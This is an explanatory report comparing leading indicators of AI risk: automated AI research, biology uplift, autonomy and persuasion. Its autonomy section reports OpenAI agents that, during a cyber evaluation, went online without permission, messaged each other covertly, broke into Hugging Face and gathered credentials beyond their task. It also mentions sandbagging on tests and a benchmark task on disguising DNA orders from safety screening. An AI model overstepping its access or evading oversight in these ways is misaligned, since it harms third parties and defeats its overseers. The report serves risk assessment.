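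AI agents have had mixed results on whole research projects. Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The results may differ because Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, whereas the agents in the independent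 test had to satisfy experts.

### From busy agents to faster progress

All these measures could rise sharply without AI progress speeding up much. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, shows why. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

In October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of 55% of the work (an invented share), the company's overall pace would only double. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the pace would rise no more than 2.2-fold, because the other 45% would take as long as before.

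People are already a bottleneck. At Anthropic, human review of code began to hold up work as the amount of code grew. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study which found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Measures of agent activity are prone to false alarms, in the sense used in the Bayes example, because they would look impressive even if the remaining human work kept progress close to its old pace.

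### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic defines its capability threshold for automated research by the pace of progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to computing power or other inputs.

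For most of 2026, Anthropic held that it had not reached this point. In May, METR, the research non-profit that measures time horizons, judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully.

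Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate as a pace about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

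Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original pace, just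 short of a doubling. Whether that meets Anthropic's definition depends on how strictly one reads "attributable". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has since adopted nearly the same view. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told American regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers expected progress as well as observed progress.

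The pace picked up around October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led under 1% of Anthropic's research. The Index therefore rose after the acceleration had begun and would have given no advance notice of it. This fits METR's account, in which AI mostly assists researchers and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The code share began climbing earlier, in 2025, but it is the measure least closely connected to progress.

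In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, nearly four months passed before Anthropic formally announced it.

### Who can read the signal

Outsiders could not have seen the acceleration clearly from public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that one could argue those models show a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Adding them also raised the estimated speed-up from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model to METR's 1.9.

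METR had unusual but limited access. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and saw internal scores, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This worry is reasonable and applies to nearly any good evidence about what speeds up AI research, so companies may be least willing to publish the most informative readings of this indicator.

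Anthropic also has a stake in the result. Rodriguez explains that it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold, so it would need those precautions sooner if it crossed the threshold earlier. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome evidence of rapid progress. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. McCandlish described this as separate from METR's assessment. How much this improves the public warning will depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

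This indicator is expensive to measure compared with a cyber range that a model can complete for $168. METR's 11-week investigation produced a wide estimate for one company. That estimate can't be compared with OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI counts agents' running time and successful tasks, while METR estimated how fast models improve.

The common-cause argument also depends on faster research producing faster progress in every domain, and the evidence for that is limited. METR cautions that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding tasks and more multi-step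 tasks. If so, part of the measured acceleration is in abilities that training already favours, and is weak evidence about progress in biology.

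## The case for watching biology directly

Some biosecurity specialists want to measure biology directly, whether or not it gives warning of anything else, because neither a cyber range nor Anthropic's index shows how much closer a novice with a model is to producing a dangerous pathogen. A cyber range measures how well a model attacks networks, and Anthropic's index measures how fast the company's models are improving at a broad set of tasks.

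### Why a proxy may not be enough

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, builds biology tests that AI developers use. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* begins with the size of the harm. A pathogen copies itself, so the damage can spread far beyond the place of release. SecureBio also thinks attackers have the advantage over defenders.

When the possible damage is very large, small differences in probability matter. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and a precaution that reliably prevents it costs $5 billion a year (invented figures). The precaution is worth taking once the yearly chance of the epidemic exceeds 0.5%. Deciding whether to pay for it therefore requires knowing whether the chance is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%, and a cyber score is far too imprecise to distinguish the two.

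SecureBio also thinks the danger is harder to recognise in biology. Because a biological attack also takes materials and laboratory work, SecureBio expects the danger to grow gradually as uplift increases, with no clear threshold. Policymakers could then be surprised both by when a dangerous capability arrives and by what should count as one. If nobody can date the biological threshold, nobody can say how far ahead of it a cyber signal comes, which makes cyber harder to use as a bellwether.

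Cyber progress also doesn't measure how far biology has come. SecureBio thinks the two are related and expects biology to follow cyber. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety likewise told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that his organisation was anticipating "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". But these expectations don't show whether models are a few months or several years from giving a novice substantial help. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of the models it buys, though SecureBio has an interest in that recommendation because it is a tester itself.

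### Virology questions

Biology tests range from written questions to laboratory work, and the more realistic ones take longer. Until recently, the evidence was thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, judged existing studies to be early-stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency.

The best-known written test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes its 322 questions, developed with 57 virologists, about practical laboratory problems. Many include images, and the developers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

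SecureBio tested about three dozen experts on questions from their own specialties that they had not helped write or review. The experts averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Among the early models, OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and its o3 outscored 95%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

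VCT scores from different sources can't always be compared. Hindustan Times reports 55% to 61% for the latest models, above the 52.0% that SecureBio called a record in April. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, leaves out the questions that need images, which make up 172 of the 279 in its version of the test. On one of SecureBio's tests in the same report, the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other, an early sign of saturation.

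AI Frontiers treated VCT scores as a reasonable proxy for useful skill and argued that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It reasoned that a few hundred people have trained in top virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. This argument assumes that users can extract most of the knowledge in a model.

A later experiment suggests that much of the models' ability is lost when novices use them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tests than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. On the VCT, however, the novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, about half of what the latest models score alone. The two scores may come from different models, but the gap is large for a test that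 involves no laboratory work.

### Biology done on a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do biological work, not just answer questions about it. The three tasks are designing DNA fragments to a specification, disguising a DNA order so that a supplier's safety screening would miss it, and programming a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Software grades the results and gives partial credit.

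The biologists recruited for comparison had a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours on the tasks in total.

| Task | Biologists' average | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70% | 100% |
| Disguising a DNA order | 22% | 39% | 78% |
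| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 51% | 100% |

The scores exclude refused attempts, and only four of the eight models answered enough of the disguise task to have a usable score. Models did worst on that task, which has no published method, and best where they could rely on well-documented protocols.

The human averages probably understate what biologists can do, because each task required a computer program. An expert would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, and several biologists lost marks for programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can do well on these tasks mainly by writing code. Better coding would therefore raise ABC-Bench scores even if a model's understanding of biology stayed the same, which limits what the benchmark can show about the link between domains.

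The robot task did carry over to a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a physical robot while a human assistant set up the equipment and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, possibly because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its work.

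### Writing a feasible plan

AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol, or step-by-step plan, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It also had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory to validate the scores.

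Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as making success "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group succeeded (an invented figure), their odds were 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. That is 2.7 times as high, which is still a large effect.

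### Novices in a laboratory

The closest thing so far to Karnofsky's uplift experiment is a trial by the non-profit Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

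The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Participants had safety training but no lessons in technique. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

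Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person isn't evidence that AI made things worse. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of finishing.

Far fewer participants finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

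The AI group did better on most of the other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after seeing the data.

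Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that its result gives some confidence that AI had no large effect. That seems right, because if AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for AISI's protocol writers, about 19 of the 77 people with AI should have finished.

Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that, in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is consistent with Active Site's trial, in which some novices succeeded with AI and some without it, so success alone doesn't show uplift.

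### Why the results disagree

The VCT measures a model's knowledge, while the trial measured what beginners could do with a model's help. VCT questions come from experts and use their vocabulary, but a beginner may not know which details to mention or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

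Laboratory work is also a chain of steps, and one weak step can hide a large gain in another. As an invented example, suppose AI raises the share of people with a sound plan from 20% to 54%, but only 10% of those people can carry it out. The share who complete the work then rises from 2% to 5.4%. In groups of 77, about four people would finish instead of one or two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

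In the DNA assembly task, choosing the wrong materials explained many failures that had first looked like a lack of hands-on skill. Among participants with AI, 56 seemed to have requested the right materials, but only 12 made the right product. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the RAND think tank. They found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

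Some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway. But choosing the materials was computer work, and the models often gave bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could show more uplift.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) question how much protection inexperience gives. They distinguish routine techniques, which they think a person can learn in days or weeks, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, a skill that takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives their view some support, since more than half of the unaided novices managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily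 on hands-on experience. Few novices completed the whole sequence, which is a reason for caution about this view, though they had only eight weeks of practice.

Given these explanations, a high VCT score shows only that one obstacle has gone. Models were already outscoring most experts on the test when the trial found no large uplift. Like the common signal in the Bayes example, the score is useful mainly for the reassurance it gives while it stays low.

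It is too early to call the VCT result a false alarm. The test will have given a warning a year or more ahead if a trial with 2026 models finds large uplift, but it will have been a poor predictor if such trials keep finding little. A written test would be better if it copied the decisions that stopped people in the laboratory. Choosing materials was one of these, and testing it would have exposed the models' weakness before the trial began.

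### One score for many tests

SecureBio combines its tests in a Bio Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The tests range from advice on failed experiments to code for laboratory machines. SecureBio uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from item response theory, a set of techniques that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form,

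expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. If a is 1, the expected score rises to 73% when capability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above.

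The index can compare old and new models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests, so it can follow progress after an individual test saturates. SecureBio also runs every model with the same settings, which removes one common reason published scores disagree. Scores on its index rise clearly over successive generations of models, although some newer models score lower because they refuse more questions.

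The index has no threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. A ten-point rise can't be translated into a number of additional novices who would succeed in a laboratory, because none of the underlying scores measures that. The index also doesn't show which skill improved. Two models could have the same score even if one is better at programming robots and the other at explaining why an experiment failed, and those skills would help different people. The index is therefore good for spotting a sudden jump, but someone still has to find out what caused it.

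### From test scores to epidemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect test results to actual harm. For its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

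That is an increase from about one in 330 to one in 67. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum counted, the extra 1.2 percentage points would amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models already match teams of top virologists on the VCT, so at least one of the conditions seems to have been met.

But the fivefold increase is a judgement, which the experts made before anyone had published a large laboratory trial. The institute later asked forecasters to predict the results of Active Site's trial, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Generalists with strong forecasting records predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. A small change is reasonable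 because the trial used models from mid-2025 and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The forecasters also expected that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would only double. They evidently had obstacles other than laboratory skill in mind. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, points to motive. He thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answers that most people don't want to commit it. Tests of a model can't measure how many people want to commit terrorism.

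### The price of a laboratory trial

Money is not the main obstacle to running more laboratory trials. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million to build the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But evaluators have to run a new trial for each new model, whereas they can reuse a question set cheaply.

Time is the bigger difficulty. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before it ended, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. SecureBio, by contrast, had GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026 and ran its written and computer-based tests before the model's release. METR's article argues that trials could become faster without losing rigour, now that researchers know more about running them.

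Even a slow trial would make the quick tests more useful. With only one large trial, nobody can estimate how much laboratory success rises with a model's test scores. A second trial could use the same tasks with more participants, giving some the mid-2025 models and others the newest ones. If people with the higher-scoring models got no further, developers would have good reason to stop treating higher scores as a sign of greater danger.

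## The case for watching autonomy or persuasion

In Active Site's trial, beginners missed out on much of the models' knowledge because they didn't know what to ask or which materials to use. A model that works alone isn't limited by a user's inexperience. People who would watch autonomy first argue that the ability to act for long periods without help makes skill in any domain dangerous, at least where the work happens on a computer. Persuasion is attractive to watch because researchers can measure its effect on real people in randomised trials that take each participant a few minutes.

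### From single steps to whole operations

Suppose an operation has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time (invented figures). If nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes the operation about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Someone supervising the model might hardly notice the difference, but without supervision it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. Getting better at repairing its own mistakes would have a similar effect. Neither improvement is specific to hacking or to research, so either could raise the danger in several domains at once.

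OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses similar reasoning. It defines "long-range autonomy" as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause a serious threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI is particularly worried about a model that combines this autonomy with strong cyber skill, because it might get past the isolated test computers and monitoring that constrain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

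Autonomy is hard to separate from the domains already discussed, though. AISI's cyber ranges and METR's software tasks require a model to work without help, so most gains in autonomy will show up in coding and cyber scores. A separate autonomy test is worth having only if it covers something those scores leave out, most obviously self-replication.

### The parts of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the model's own weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy on it and keeping that copy running. Its 20 evaluations cover these parts with tasks such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

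AISI has published a series of results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to get a copy running and keep access to the machine.

That unevenness matters because self-replication requires all four parts. Suppose a model succeeds at them 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time (invented figures). Its average is 60%, but if the parts are independent, it completes all four in only about 6% of attempts. The average can rise mostly through gains on the easy early parts while the model still rarely completes all four. The weakest part would be a better indicator than the average.

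AISI also ran these tests in controlled settings, on simplified versions of the real tasks. When it published the series, it thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

A second gap lies between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A criminal who uses a model for hacking supplies the intention, so an evaluator mostly needs to know how skilled the model is. But self-replication is mainly a worry if models attempt it unasked, and AISI had not seen any model do so. AISI had also found that models can underperform on tests when told to, though it had not caught one doing this unprompted. If models did, a low autonomy score would no longer be reassuring.

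### Two months of smaller signs

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far of models acting without permission. It happened during cyber evaluations that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the account of the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

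| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and going online |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
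| 4–8 July | Agents' activity brings down the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes evaluations; agents go online again |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the agents' activity, links it to Hugging Face and discloses its involvement |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for solutions elsewhere. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Most already had the answer the test required but carried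 on because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

By these dates, OpenAI's staff first noticed the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came 13 days before it. That was too little time to build a security programme but enough to stop an evaluation, which the company didn't do. OpenAI explains that the people who handled the July outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. It concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

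The evidence for the early signs comes mainly from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate independently, but Fortune (2026) reports that their review covered only 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI also searched the training records of the model that drove most of the attack. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch and sent each other unauthorised messages, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. A rate that climbs like this over weeks would be a better leading indicator than a single breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is close to choosing an indicator after the outcome is known. To find out whether the trend predicts break-ins, researchers would need the same measurements from training runs that didn't lead to one. There could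 be many such runs, since models have found ways to cheat on their tasks for at least a decade and most of the tricks are harmless.

### An early sign or the event itself

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". The harm was far below what OpenAI counts as severe, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the breach was an early sign for anyone worried about harm on that scale. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out, fairly cautiously, what it could do.

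The incident looks more like long-range autonomy itself than an early warning of it. Agents spent days attacking a real company, though no human directed them to, which comes close to OpenAI's own definition of long-range autonomy. Self-replication is a separate question, but some agents did start collecting credentials and access that might help the group, beyond what their own tasks needed. This is closer than ordinary cheating to the resource-gathering half of RepliBench.

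The incident is weaker evidence that autonomy can warn of danger in other domains. Cyber skill and unsanctioned action appeared together in the same models, and the agents could not have got out without the cyber skill, so autonomy did not appear early enough to warn of cyber ability here. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't limited to one company. But these models were being tested, and a model whose task is to attack computers will tend to misbehave by attacking the wrong ones. A model that overstepped while answering biology questions might leave much less evidence for investigators.

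 A published count of small oversteps, training run by training run, would probably be more useful here than another autonomy score.

### Persuasion in large trials

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers assigned people at random and compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

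Most of the models' persuasive power did not depend on size. The estimates below show how many points each change added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Automatic selection of the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
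| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

Post-training is the tuning that follows a model's main training. On the fitted trend, a difference as large as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times as much compute. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, though both are probably much larger.

In the automatic selection, a model writes at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model trained on earlier conversations picks the one most likely to change the person's mind. This lifted a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, but commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

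Among open models with identical tuning, larger ones were more persuasive, with ten times the compute adding 1.8 points. Among models that companies had tuned in their own ways, the same increase added an estimated 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9), so size was almost no help in predicting which would be more persuasive.

### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. AI outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points.

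In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

Much of AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from speed. AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

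AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### What tuning does to the signal

Persuasion is easier to measure convincingly than biological uplift. The trials measure the change in people's opinions directly, and random assignment shows that the conversation caused it. The ability has also developed early, with models already beating experts at persuasion in text conversations. Persuasion is weaker on the third requirement for a bellwether, that progress in it should make progress elsewhere more likely.

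If a company can make a model 3.5 points more persuasive by changing its post-training, a jump in persuasion may show only that the post-training changed. The small open model became about 50% more persuasive without any sign that it had improved at hacking or laboratory planning. Fast writing is even less informative because any fluent chatbot can do it, even in a future where models never become dangerous at anything else. In that respect it is much like the common signal in the Bayes example.

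A flat persuasion score wouldn't be very reassuring either. People can read only so much in nine minutes and may be willing to change their minds only so far, so scores could level off because of these human limits while the models kept improving at everything else.

The same objection applies to coding and cyber, but the skills tested on a cyber range are more likely to be useful elsewhere than the habit of packing a reply with claims. There is also some evidence that general ability still matters in persuasion, since the most consistently persuasive model in the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, was also among the stronger models at cyber tasks. Researchers could settle much of this by giving many models the same persuasion prompt and comparing the results with their scores in other domains.

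### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Under the revised framework, it tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through them one by one. It is very unlikely that OpenAI removed persuasion because it could not be measured.

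In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion from a core risk to a broader social and regulatory issue. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

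OpenAI's decision is weak evidence about whether persuasion is a useful indicator, because OpenAI's criteria, like Karnofsky's, are for choosing dangers rather than indicators. The same revision moved long-range autonomy and self-replication from the tracked categories to a research list, because OpenAI thought its accounts of how they would cause harm were not mature enough. The Hugging Face breach came 15 months later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber.

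The 2025 framework still covers persuasion in one small way, because OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people, where necessary, into helping with an attack. Neither set of persuasion experiments tested this. An agent trying to get a password from a stranger needs to fool only one person, so a small average shift in opinion doesn't help it.

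## Whether abilities in different domains rise together

If most progress in AI improves many abilities at once, evaluators could watch one index of general ability and treat a jump in it as a warning for every risk domain. Training a larger model on more data tends to bring this kind of broad improvement. But some methods are narrower. Picking the most persuasive of a dozen replies, for example, improves persuasiveness and probably no other ability. If much of AI progress is this specific, a general index will miss some dangerous jumps, and evaluators will have to measure each domain separately.

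Whether abilities rise together also limits how useful any bellwether domain can be. If one common factor drives progress in every domain, an average of many tests should track it better than cyber scores alone, because the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. If the domains progress independently, cyber scores can't be used to predict progress in biology. Watching a single domain makes most sense if it is much cheaper to test than the others or reliably moves first.

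### Putting every model on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score for general ability. Calculating that score takes some statistical work because models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop using old benchmarks once models score near the maximum, and early models often have no scores on new ones. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links the benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them.

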